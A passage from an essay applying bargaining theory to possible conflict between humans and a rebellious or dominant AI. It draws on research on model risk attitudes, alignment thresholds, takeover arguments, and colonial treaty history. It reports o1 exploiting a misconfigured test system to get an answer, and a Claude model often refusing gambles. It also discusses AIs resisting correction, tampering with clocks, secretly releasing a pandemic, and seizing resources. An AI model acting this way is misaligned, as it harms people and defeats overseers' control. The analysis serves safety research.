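Current models may be moving away from the caution that this proposal needs. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount, which they varied from 5 to 15 tokens to find where each model valued the two options equally. The options were equal at 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as exact risk neutrality. They attribute the trend to newer models more often calculating the average payoffs and choosing the option with the higher one.

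Anthropic's models were an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse and less consistent, and its answer shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the choices together or separately. Claude Opus 5.5 was more risk-averse still and very often refused to choose. Training may explain some of the differences between models. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 language models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 per cent higher ethics score reduced a model's appetite for risk by 2 to 8 per cent.

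A model that calculates averages in a token game may just be treating the question as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such answers might not predict what a model would do as an agent. They also tested only even odds, while a rebellion might offer a small chance of an enormous gain.

Developers can make models more risk-averse, but they can safely train them only on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the caution carries over to large ones. The researchers trained models on choices with prizes of up to $100, then offered them choices with prizes far larger than the world economy. One option stood for cooperating with humans and another for rebelling. Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, chose to cooperate about 2 per cent of the time. Training it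 to imitate risk-averse answers raised the figure to 70 per cent, training it on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52 per cent, and adjusting its activations raised it to 39 per cent.

This is a large change, given how different the prizes were. But a model that cooperated 70 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail to cooperate at least once in ten such independent choices.

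Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a risk-averse character instead of showing models the right answers to gambles. They wrote short lists of first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and trained four models with 9 to 31 billion parameters to behave as if one of these lists were always in their context. They trained the models on open-ended situations and kept menus of numerical gambles for testing.

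They then changed the form of the test, for example by replacing numbers with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. On both Qwen models, the best version chose the suitably risk-averse option in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious and turned down good bets in every case designed to check for this.

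All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. Salamon had suggested short-sightedness as a safety measure, because an AI that cared only about the next second would never plan an escape. But it might tamper with its clock. A short-sighted AI would also care less about future wages, which could make it harder to pay for its cooperation.

### Humans who will accept no risk of losing control

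Humans may be the more risk-averse side. Salamon mentioned an informal finding that most people would choose a happy ordinary life over a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting for an almost unimaginable number of years. If war were the only threat to human control, people who felt this way would give up a great deal to avoid it. In the earlier example, humans who valued a share at its square root would let the AI have a share of up to 0.84.

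But a settlement that leaves a powerful AI running may also put human control at risk. Suppose humans think they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they fight now, and a 15 per cent chance of losing it eventually if they settle. If they care only about keeping control, they should fight, however large a share of resources the AI offers them. The AI could change their minds only by reducing the risk of settling to below 10 per cent, perhaps by accepting closer supervision. Human caution can therefore lead to either large concessions or an early war, depending on whether fighting or settling seems more likely to end in a loss of control.

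A government might instead declare that it will accept no risk of losing control. If every option carries some risk, this rule forbids fighting as well as settling, so the government still has to compare the two.

### Spite and refusal to compromise

Clifton lists spite and unforgivingness alongside risk-seeking as preferences that make conflict more likely. A spiteful AI values harm to its opponent, and an unforgiving AI would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept less than the settlement it wants.

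Suppose an AI values its own share but subtracts s times whatever humans get. With even odds, and with war lowering each side's material payoff by 0.1, the smallest share it will accept is (0.4 + 0.6s)/(1 + s). Without spite (s = 0), this is 0.4. If the AI cares as much about hurting humans as about helping itself (s = 1), it is 0.5. Humans will still concede up to 0.6, so spite halves the bargaining range. Some of the range remains for any finite s, and it disappears only if the AI cares about nothing except harming humans.

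Milder spite still reduces how much the two sides can overestimate their own chances of winning before war becomes unavoidable. When s is 1, their estimates can add up to at most 1.1, compared with 1.2 without spite.

An unforgiving AI that insists on a share of 0.55 can have peace, because humans would rather concede that much than fight. If humans are equally unforgiving and insist on 0.5, the two sides fight, even though an ordinary opponent would accept either demand. They behave as if they had committed themselves to incompatible demands, though neither chose to.

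Training could encourage such preferences if it selected the agents that did best relative to their opponents. An agent that gives up one point to make its opponent lose three improves its relative position by two. Clifton points to similar reasoning in evolutionary game theory, where spite and aggression towards outsiders can spread under some conditions. Contests that kept only the winner could also favour risk-seeking, since a gamble with a poor average result may be an agent's best chance of coming first. An agent that mostly bargained with opponents who gave way might learn never to compromise.

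An AI could also learn these preferences from people. When people argue or negotiate, they are sometimes more hostile than they would endorse on reflection. An AI that inferred people's values from their behaviour might mistake this hostility for something they value. Clifton suggests removing the training environments that reward these preferences, and developing tests and interpretability methods to detect such preferences.

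Clifton thinks an AI is quite unlikely to be so spiteful or unforgiving that it would lose nothing by fighting. Short of such extremes, an AI would also want things other than to harm or punish its opponent, and it would usually lose some of them in a conflict. Clifton worries more that milder spite or unforgivingness would add to the other causes of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

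## When a dominant AI can fight at almost no cost

An AI with no spite could still leave humans with almost nothing if it could win a war easily. In the bargaining model, its payoff from war is p − cA, where p is its chance of winning and cA is its losses from fighting. Humans can therefore keep at most (1 − p) + cA, which is their chance of winning plus the AI's losses. Both terms shrink as the AI gets stronger.

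Suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning a war and would lose 0.5 per cent of the stake's value by fighting. It would then demand at least 98.5 per cent of the stake to settle, leaving humans at most 1.5 per cent.

| AI's chance of winning | AI's losses from war | Least the AI accepts | Most humans can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 | 7% |
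| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.985 | 1.5% |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 0.02% |

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war narrows but does not disappear, because fighting still costs something. Unequal power alone therefore does not explain war in this model, but it makes the terms of peace terrible for humanity. If the stake were the Earth's land, a 1.5 per cent share would be too small for everyone now alive, who would need about 4 per cent even at the population density of Bangladesh.

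If humans have a 0.01 chance of winning and expect war losses above 0.01 of the value at stake, they would already rather hand over everything than fight. Higher expected human losses would then give the AI no more reason to make a generous offer, even if the war would kill everyone rather than a few million people.

### When peace is a burden to the AI

These figures don't include any loss to the AI from living alongside humans. Slantchev's lecture lists "costs of peace" as a cause of war separate from private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes. Powell's example of a state that tires of paying for deterrence also fits this category. A dominant AI might have to guard its computers against sabotage indefinitely, and it might worry that the surviving humans would build a rival.

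If these burdens reduce the value of peace to the AI by k, the most humans can keep falls to (1 − p) + cA − k. Suppose k is 0.02 in the example above. Even if humans handed over everything, the AI would get only 0.98 from peace and 0.985 from war, so it would prefer war to any settlement. A 2 per cent chance that humans would one day build another AI that took everything would be enough to produce this result, if winning a war would remove that danger.

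Humans could try to make themselves less of a burden by giving up the computers they would need to build a rival. Suppose this lowers k to 0.001, but also raises the AI's chance of winning to 0.999 and lowers its losses from war to 0.003. Peace becomes possible again, but humans could keep at most 0.3 per cent, because disarming removes most of what made the AI willing to concede anything.

### A prize so large that damage hardly matters

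Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value of the stake, so the same damage counts for less when the prize is bigger. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) notes that the Earth catches about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's light. If an AI expected to collect all of the Sun's light, and could still get its machines into space after a war, the complete ruin of the Earth would reduce the amount it eventually collected by only that fraction.

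The risk of defeat does not shrink in the same way. A 1 per cent chance of losing the war is a 1 per cent chance of losing the Sun, so a risk-neutral AI should be willing to concede up to 1 per cent of the Sun's energy to avoid fighting. That is about 22 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. War would be better for the AI than leaving the Earth its sunlight only if its chance of defeat and its losses from fighting added up to less than about one part in two billion.

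*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an essay on whether trade would protect humans, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that the longer the future is, or the more efficient the AI becomes, the lower the chance of success at which it would rebel. Which conclusion is right depends on what the AI gets from peace. If it gets a fixed wage, and the prize is worth more than a million times that wage, it should rebel even at a one-in-a-million chance of success. But if it expects to own 99 per cent of the resources lawfully, it should fight for the rest only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of winning. A vast prize therefore makes war tempting mainly to an AI that would get little or none of it in peace.

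Any such concession would also face the usual commitment problem once the risk to the AI had passed.

### Peace that leaves humans worse off than before AI

Mohseni's main argument is about how good peace would be for humans. Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would end up with if talks failed. The pre-AI baseline, how well off humans were before advanced AI existed, can be much better for them. A settlement can therefore be peaceful, waste nothing and leave both sides better off than if talks had failed, but still leave humans worse off than if they had never built the AI.

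In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share x.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ | The AI's capability: how much of its goal it could achieve with all the resources |
| θ | Its independence: the fraction of that output it could produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure |
| γ | The cost of conflict for the AI: the fraction of κ it would lose if talks failed |
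| α | Its alignment: the weight, from 0 to 1, that it gives to human welfare instead of its own goal |
| s | How productive resources are in human hands |
| x_h | The share humans need to be as well off as they were before AI |

Humans get a payoff of 1 − e^(−sx) from a share x of the resources, where s is how productive the resources are. Before AI, humans held all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline payoff, b_H, is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive (s = 10), humans can reach the same payoff with a tenth of the resources, so x_h is 0.1.

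Suppose the AI does not care about humans (α = 0). Losing their cooperation would take away 1 − θ of its potential output, and conflict would take away γ. Mohseni proves that humans can be better off than before AI only if these add up to more than they need:

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

For a fully independent AI, θ is 1 and the condition becomes x_h < γ. If humans need a tenth of the resources, the condition holds only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

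The AI's capability affects this condition indirectly, through γ. Suppose humans could destroy 2 units of the AI's output. If the AI could produce 10 units, γ is 0.2 and humans have enough leverage. If it could produce 100, γ is only 0.02 and they don't, even though they can do the same damage. A threat that grew with the AI, such as a working off-switch in every new data centre, would avoid this. Mohseni recommends preserving the human ability to harm an AI if talks fail, and tracking how much of its labour, chips and power still depends on people.

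Peace can leave humans below their baseline. Suppose, for example, that s is 10, the AI is fully independent and uncaring, and γ is 0.05. If talks failed, humans would lose half of their pre-AI payoff and be left with 0.316.

1. The AI would lose 5 per cent of its output if talks failed, so it will concede any share below 0.05.
2. A share of 0.038 would give humans a payoff of 0.316, so they will accept anything above that.
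3. Both sides therefore prefer any share between 0.038 and 0.05 to failure.
4. Even the best of these gives humans a payoff of only 0.393, which is 38 per cent below their baseline.

Both sides would be right to sign. A political scientist who asked only whether they would fight would count this as a success.

Enough leverage makes a good settlement for humans possible but does not guarantee it. If γ were 0.15, the AI would concede up to 0.15 if it had to, but one that could bargain hard enough would still hold humans to about 0.038. Mohseni shows that this can happen even when the AI can produce nothing without humans. It only has to give them enough to keep them working or enough to stop them from walking away, whichever is more, and either amount can be less than they had before.

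Mohseni also computed an illustrative future in which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power rise together. Trade stopped keeping humans above their baseline while the AI still needed them for about two-thirds of its potential output. Humans had enough leverage at that point for a better settlement, but the AI's bargaining power kept them from getting it. The timing depends on invented parameters, but the example gives a reason not to assume that humans are safe for as long as AI needs them.

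### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI is fully independent and humans cannot hurt it, only its concern for them can keep them above the baseline. Giving them the share x_h reduces the AI's goal output by κx_h and gives humans a payoff of b_H instead of nothing. The AI prefers this only if αb_H is greater than (1 − α)κx_h. The required degree of alignment, α*, therefore has a lower limit:

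α* ≥ κx_h/(κx_h + b_H)

This limit holds however the two sides bargain. With s = 10 and x_h = 0.1, it rises quickly as the AI becomes more capable:

| Capability κ | Output the AI gives up | Lower limit on α* | α* if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

At κ = 100, the AI has to value a unit of human welfare about 16 times as highly as a unit of its own goal. Mohseni cautions that a figure such as 0.94 means little by itself because it depends on the units used for the two payoffs. The stronger claim is that, whatever the units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment if the AI's goal is insatiable and it has more and more use for the resources that humans need.

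The lower limit need not approach 1 if AI reduces human resource needs at the same rate. If κ and s both rise to 100, humans need only a hundredth of the resources and the lower limit is still 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that human needs would keep shrinking fast enough, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce the amounts only so far.

The results depend heavily on this assumption. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. About 42 per cent of them required an alignment of at least 0.9 when the value of the AI's goal grew with its capability, and none did when it didn't. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but both sets of runs used the same values for the other parameters, so those values can't explain the difference.

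The lower limit also assumes that humans have no leverage left, and even a little leverage reduces it a lot. The AI with κ = 100 gives up 10 units of output if it leaves humans their tenth. If γ is 0.08 instead of 0, it would lose 8 units by failing to agree, so its concern for humans has to make up for only the other 2. An alignment of about 0.19 is then enough for it to accept such a settlement, instead of 0.94, although neither that alignment nor that leverage would be enough alone. The AI would still do better in a world without humans, and it might bargain for a smaller concession.

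An AI might also learn to care about something measurable that only partly tracks human welfare, such as reported satisfaction. In Mohseni's model, an AI with an alignment of 0.95 whose measure tracks welfare with a fidelity of 0.5 behaves like an AI with an alignment of about 0.90, which is too low at κ = 100.

People may want a settlement to preserve their ability to correct the AI as well as give them resources. If no amount of wealth would make up for losing that ability entirely, an AI with all the bargaining power has to care enough to accept correction. Its alignment α must satisfy α ≥ ρg/(ρg + c), where c is how much humans value control, g is how well the AI achieves its goal under the settlement, and ρ is the chance that humans with full control would correct it. With c = 0.2, g = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the AI needs an alignment of 0.67. If better oversight raises ρ to 0.9, it needs 0.78,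 because it has more to lose by submitting. This requirement does not grow with the AI's capability, and it applies even to an AI whose goal is limited.

### Whether such an AI would bargain at all

Goldstein leaves very powerful systems out of his analysis because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. The top row of the first table describes a strategic problem in which the AI has to think hard about what humans would do, but in the bottom row it hardly needs to. The bargaining model still predicts an outcome there, but nearly everything that matters to humans depends on what the AI wants.

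The comparison with ants is a little misleading, though. People don't bargain with ants, partly because ants are weak but also because ants can't understand an offer or keep a promise. Humans could do both, so a dominant AI could make a deal with them if it had any reason to.

Yudkowsky argues that a dominant AI would have no reason to spare humanity, and he rejects the view that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he could afford it. Yudkowsky also does not expect comparative advantage to save humans by making trade with them worthwhile. An AI could get more from the sunlight than from anything humans would make with it, just as owners stopped feeding horses whose work was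 worth less than their hay.

This argument assumes that AIs would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects them to because companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for hard problems rewards persistence. In one hacking test of OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, the target computer failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a new copy of the target, and obtained the answer directly. That is good evidence of persistence at an assigned task, but much weaker evidence that a future AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky adds that if one company were content with an easygoing AI, its competitors would build more ambitious ones.

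Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." On this view, an AI may never decide to attack, so a theory of war would not be needed to explain the deaths. People could starve because an AI covered farmland with solar panels, just as fish die when a builder drains a pond.

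Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks the opposite is more likely. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) cites Fearon's work and argues that different values do not by themselves lead rational agents to fight. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could own property, trade and buy paperclips openly, while theft or violence would risk getting it shut down, and then it would get no more paperclips. The argument is strong for an AI that can still lose. It also fits the earlier calculation, since an AI that can get most of the prize lawfully risks far more than it gains by fighting for the rest.

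Barnett argues that as humans lose influence in the more distant future, AIs will find it easier to harm them but have less reason to. Hunter-gatherers rarely stand in the way of a modern person's plans, so few people have a reason to attack them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies might have a reason.

People kill wild animals without meaning to when they clear land, and one objection is that AIs could harm humans the same way. Barnett gives reasons to expect AIs to treat humans better. Humans can negotiate and keep agreements. AIs might protect weaker agents because each of them could one day be weak compared with its successors, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. Humans might also upgrade themselves or upload their minds to computers. Barnett expects even a fairly bad outcome to give humans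 something like a comfortable retirement. He doubts that they would be worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would add so much to the economy.

The hunter-gatherer argument works for only one of the AI's possible motives, avoiding the burden of living alongside humans (k in the earlier formula). That burden does shrink as humans become weaker. But an AI that wants humans' land and energy would want them just as much if humans were harmless. Mohseni concedes that if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, humans would lose nothing when talks failed and would keep their baseline. Even without violence, an AI could leave humans below that baseline by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

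A commenter on Barnett's essay objected that as war becomes less risky and less damaging for AIs, the deal they offer humans gets worse, until they offer a painless death in exchange for not resisting. Technically, both sides would still prefer this bargain to a fight. The commenter also pointed out that some harms can't be negotiated over. An AI might benefit from secretly releasing a pandemic but be unable to threaten one openly without getting caught, so humans would never have the chance to offer concessions to prevent it. And if humans did make concessions, the same AI or another could return with a larger demand.

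### AIs that still want something from humans

A model by Thompson (2025) gives more formal support to the idea that a selfish superintelligence would hold back. If humans can move to a rival AI, each AI has to treat them well enough to keep them. If a single AI controls everyone, it benefits from what they produce, so it acts like a rational autocrat who taxes people instead of ruining them. Even an AI with no long-term stake may prefer trading on credit to stealing, because humans can withhold what they have yet to produce.

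Suppose an AI rules as a rational autocrat and takes a share of what humans produce. Humans work less as the share rises, and their output falls in a straight line, from full production when the AI takes nothing to zero when it takes everything. The AI then collects the most by taking half. It gets a quarter of what humans could have produced, and they keep another quarter. They survive, and the AI has no reason to fight them, but they may be far poorer than before. If the AI could get more than a quarter by using their land and energy itself, it would stop taxing them and seize those resources.

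All of Thompson's reasons for restraint therefore apply only if human output is worth more to the AI than anything else it could do with the same resources. Mohseni finds a similar limit on competition among AIs. If several AIs bid for human cooperation, they can drive the human share up to 1 − θ, but this maximum falls to zero as the AIs stop needing human cooperation.

### Slight care and cheap humans

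Some people expect humans to survive because an AI would only have to care about them slightly to spare them. A reader who replied to Yudkowsky cited arguments by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with which Shulman has also expressed agreement. Keeping humans alive would take relatively little energy. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, could power every living human body. He objects that even slight concern for humans would have to come from somewhere, and he doubts that developers can instill it in an AI.

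How little care would be enough depends on how the AI values additional resources. In Mohseni's formula, suppose humans need only the Earth's share of the Sun's light and κ is 100. The alignment required is then less than one ten-millionth. But κ measures what the AI could achieve with all the available resources, which now include all the Sun's light. If the AI values each unit of sunlight equally, κ grows by the same factor that x_h shrinks. The value it could get from the Earth's sunlight, κx_h, is then the same as if the rest of the Sun did not exist, so the size of the solar system does not reduce the care needed. If instead the AI has diminishing returns and would barely miss the last billionth of its resources, very little care could be enough.

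### How easy taking over would have to be

Yudkowsky and Barnett agree that humans would need only a tiny share of what a dominant AI could control. They mainly disagree about whether the AI would lose almost nothing by taking that share too. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* finds the same assumption in older arguments about AI risk, many of which depend on AIs that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, whether to seek power becomes a much more complicated trade-off for an AI.

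If the prize is the Sun, taking the Earth's sunlight would be worth the risk of losing everything else only if the AI's chance of failure was below about one in two billion. No AI could reasonably be that confident while humans still had armies, nuclear weapons and control of the computers it ran on. Barnett's case for compromise is strong in that period, if humans let the AI share in what it helps to produce. But a century after humans had given up all of those things, an AI with an insatiable goal and no concern for people could have little to fear, and if it was patient, it could keep every agreement until then.

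## What colonial and settler history shows about very unequal bargaining

No historical power has been as safe from its opponents as an AI that could take the Earth with almost no losses. The closest cases are colonial, where settlers and their governments dealt with Indigenous peoples who were often much weaker but could still hurt them. If bargaining theory is right, the two sides should usually have reached deals that reflected their relative power. Wars should have started where one of the theory's causes of war prevented a deal.

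### Buying land and taking it

*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) argues that settlers in the United States bought land from Native nations or took it by force depending on which left them better off. According to a summary in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties between the United States and Native nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and the number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War.

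Anderson and McChesney explained this change by looking at who did the fighting and who paid for it. Until the Mexican War of 1846–48, settlers who wanted to take land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A permanent federal army let them gain land while soldiers fought and taxpayers paid. It also created officers and officials whose careers and budgets depended on war. Growing American strength does not explain the change by itself, because a stronger United States could have demanded more land for less money, and Native nations would have had more reason to accept.

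To test this, they estimated how the number of battles changed after each war, allowing for changes in population and newly settled land. The Mises Institute reports that they attributed almost 12 extra battles a year to the Mexican War and around 25 to the Civil War. Birzer (2017) notes in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* that Anderson's later book puts the Mexican War figure at almost 11.

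These estimates cannot cleanly separate the army's effect from that of other changes at the time. The Mexican War also added a vast territory, and a gold rush soon followed. Settlement was moving onto the Plains, where nations followed the bison and had less clearly defined land rights than the farming peoples of the East. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that this made purchases harder to arrange. Battle counts also miss a lot of violence. Settlers and militias in California killed thousands of Native people between 1846 and 1873, often in raids on villages. Local volunteers did much of this killing, though the state and federal governments later repaid much of what the militias spent.

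The legal scholar Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, agrees that open war was the exception and attributes this, as bargaining theory would, to the great damage that even the weaker side could do. King Philip's War of 1675–76 damaged or destroyed more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. The United States later fought three battles for what is now the Midwest, and suffered crushing defeats in the first two before winning the region. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that it could get the land "by purchase at less expense" than by war.

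But Kades thinks "raid or trade" is a false choice, because American negotiators mixed payment with bluffs, bribes, fraud and threats. In his example, a peaceful sale creates a gain of 10 for the two sides to share. If both refuse to compromise, they fight, which leaves the United States with 2 and the tribe with nothing. If only the United States holds firm, it gets 9 and the tribe gets 1. If only the tribe holds firm, it gets 7 and the United States gets 3. So even a tribe that was certain to lose a war could get most of the gain if it convinced the Americans it would fight. Bluffs and threats helped the Americans get closer to 9.

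Kades also reports that one or two colonial victories were usually enough to persuade the Native peoples of a region that war was not worth fighting. This suggests that some early wars began because the two sides disagreed about their relative strength, and that the fighting resolved the disagreement. But the fighting also killed many of the people who could have fought again, so the later peace doesn't prove that anyone had changed their mind.

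### How the terms hardened

Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes his 2012 study of how treaty terms changed. He collected about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911, converted them into machine-readable text and measured how similar their wording was. He then used typical examples that historians already knew to help place every agreement on a scale from less to more harsh, according to what the tribe had to accept.

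Spirling found that treaty terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. He found little sign of a change in 1871, when Congress took away the president's power to make treaties with tribes, although historians often treat that year as the turning point. The earlier date fits the account in the Encyclopedia of the Great Plains, in which the colonising powers made treaties at first because they could not defeat Native nations, but the population balance swung against those nations after 1812.

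Spirling concludes that particular institutions make little difference to the weaker party when its opponent has overwhelming power. This suggests that legal rights alone might not keep the peace between humans and AI. However, his scale covers only what the treaties required, so a treaty with mild terms would count as mild even if settlers ignored it.

The law also stopped settlers from bidding against each other for Native land, which kept the price low. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could buy land from Native nations. In Mohseni's model, humans get a larger share when several AIs compete for their cooperation, but those AIs would also have reason to agree on a single buyer, since that would keep the humans' share low.

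The stronger side could also lower the price of land by making refusal worse for the weaker side. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model this in four steps. Settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and disrupting food supplies. The Indigenous group then decides how much to resist, the settlers offer a payment for the land, and the group accepts or goes to war. The settlers use violence in the first step to pay less in the third, and a count of wars alone would leave this violence out.

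In an invented example, land is worth 100 to each side, the group has a 0.3 chance of keeping it in a war, and war would cost each side 10. The group expects 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so it will sell for anything above 20. Settlers expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60, so they will pay up to 40. If hunger and raids first cut the group's chance of winning to 0.15, it will sell for anything above 5.

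Their model also allows for a group that has little use for what settlers offer. In the original example, if each unit of payment is worth only 0.4 to the group, it needs a payment of at least 50 to match the 20 it expects from fighting. Settlers will pay at most 40, so no price is better than war for both sides. Land can therefore be an indivisible stake even when the buyer is rich, because the owner may not regard money as compensation.

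Each sale could also weaken the seller's position in the next one, because it brought settlers to the edge of the land the seller still held. Kades describes how the settlers' farms and livestock drove away the game that Native hunters depended on, so that land near a settlement was soon worth less to the hunters.

### Cherokee treaties and removal

The Cherokee made a series of treaties with the United States from 1785 onwards, each of which ceded some land and guaranteed the rest. Settlers crossed the new boundaries anyway, and the federal government made some effort to stop them. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* recounts that Washington had General Josiah Harmar evict settlers because he feared a war, but more kept coming. By 1786 the Cherokee and several northern nations had formed an alliance in response.

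In 1802 the federal government promised Georgia that it would obtain the Native land inside the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. It had already guaranteed much of that land to the Cherokee. The two promises were compatible only while the Cherokee were willing to sell, and in the 1820s their leaders refused to give up any more. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and later made unauthorised land sales punishable by death.

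Georgia responded by claiming authority over Cherokee territory, and prospectors poured in after the discovery of gold. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which authorised the president to exchange land in the West for land in the East. Georgia's governor, whom Kades quotes, said that year that treaties had been "expedients" for getting land without bloodshed. The Cherokee took their case to court. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that the state's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia kept enforcing them and President Andrew Jackson did not make it comply.

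In 1835 a small group of Cherokee who thought removal was inevitable signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the whole eastern homeland for $5 million and land in the West. The signers had no authority from the Cherokee government, and thousands of Cherokee signed petitions against the treaty. The Senate approved it by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers rounded up most of the remaining Cherokee, about 16,000 people, and forced them west. Estimates of the deaths vary, but a common one is 4,000.

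Mistakes about strength explain very little here. Cherokee leaders knew they would lose a war, and chose lawsuits and petitions instead. The settlement failed because the population balance moved steadily against them and the federal government would not protect them from a state whose voters wanted the land. This is a clear example of the commitment problem caused by shifting power. It also shows that the weaker side can lose almost everything without a war.

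### New Zealand from the treaty to the wars

When British officials and Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, the newcomers were the weaker side. About 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom had guns. More than 500 chiefs signed, nearly all on a copy in Māori.

In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, the chiefs gave up sovereignty to the Queen, while in the Māori text they gave up *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, full chiefly authority over their lands, villages and treasures. Many chiefs probably expected a governor who would control unruly settlers and leave them in charge of their own people. The disagreement mattered little at first, because the governor lacked the power to rule most Māori districts. In a war in the far north in 1845–46, British troops struggled against Māori fortifications and won no clear victory.

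Migration then quickly changed the balance. By 1858 the settlers, at about 59,000, slightly outnumbered Māori. That year several tribes joined in support of a Māori king, partly to stop the sale of land. They had seen that each sale brought more settlers, which increased the pressure to sell.

War began in 1860 over a block of land at Waitara, in Taranaki. One man, Te Teira, offered to sell it, but the senior chief, Wiremu Kīngi, refused to allow the sale. Governor Thomas Gore Browne accepted Teira's offer and sent troops when Kīngi's people obstructed the survey. Browne hoped for a quick success, but the fighting lasted a year and ended in a truce. In 1863 his successor, George Grey, invaded the Waikato, the heartland of the king's supporters. Britain eventually committed more than 10,000 soldiers to the wars, and the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares.

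Several of the theory's causes of war were present. Migration gave the Māori tribes a reason to resist before they became even weaker. Browne misjudged how well they would fight. The two sides also disagreed about what they had agreed to, a problem the standard bargaining model leaves out because it assumes both sides can read a deal the same way. The land was not inherently indivisible, since Māori had sold plenty of it before, but the king's supporters would not accept sales continuing without end.

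New Zealand also gives some support to Anderson and McChesney's argument about who pays. Settlers stood to gain land from the wars, while British taxpayers funded most of the troops. Once Britain began to withdraw the troops in the later 1860s, the colonial government became more cautious. The Māori king and his followers had retreated to rugged country in the middle of the North Island, and the government did not try to take it by force. They governed themselves there until the early 1880s, when the government had to negotiate with them for a railway route.

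### Tasmania's Black War

Britain founded a colony in Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, in 1803 without a treaty and treated the land as its own. Violence was sporadic while the colonists were few. In the 1820s their number rose to more than 20,000, and sheep farmers took over the grasslands where Aboriginal people hunted. Convict stockmen and settlers killed Aboriginal people and abducted women. Aboriginal bands attacked isolated huts, killing more than 200 colonists, and lost several hundred people in the fighting.

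In 1828 Governor George Arthur tried to divide the island by ordering Aboriginal people to stay out of the settled districts unless they had passes. But he had not negotiated this boundary with anyone, he had no reliable way to explain it, and it cut Aboriginal people off from food they needed. He also failed to stop colonists from attacking them. Later that year he declared martial law.

In 1830 more than 2,000 soldiers, convicts and settlers formed a line across the island to drive the remaining bands into a peninsula, but they captured only two people. The colonists had greatly overestimated their enemy. The two groups they feared most had only 26 people in total when they came in under an agreement at the end of 1831.

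George Augustus Robinson, whom Arthur had sent to make contact, had persuaded them to stop fighting. Exactly what he promised is unclear. The government moved them, and nearly all the other survivors, to Flinders Island, where most died of disease. In 1846 some of those still alive petitioned Queen Victoria, saying that they had not been prisoners of war and had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur.

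Ending the war by talking had therefore been possible, even after years of killing, but no one had been able to speak for both the government and the men on the frontier and enforce a boundary. Arthur later regretted that Britain had made no treaty when the colony began. A treaty might not have lasted, however, because the colony's wealth came from the land that Aboriginal people needed to live on.

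### How some weaker peoples kept more

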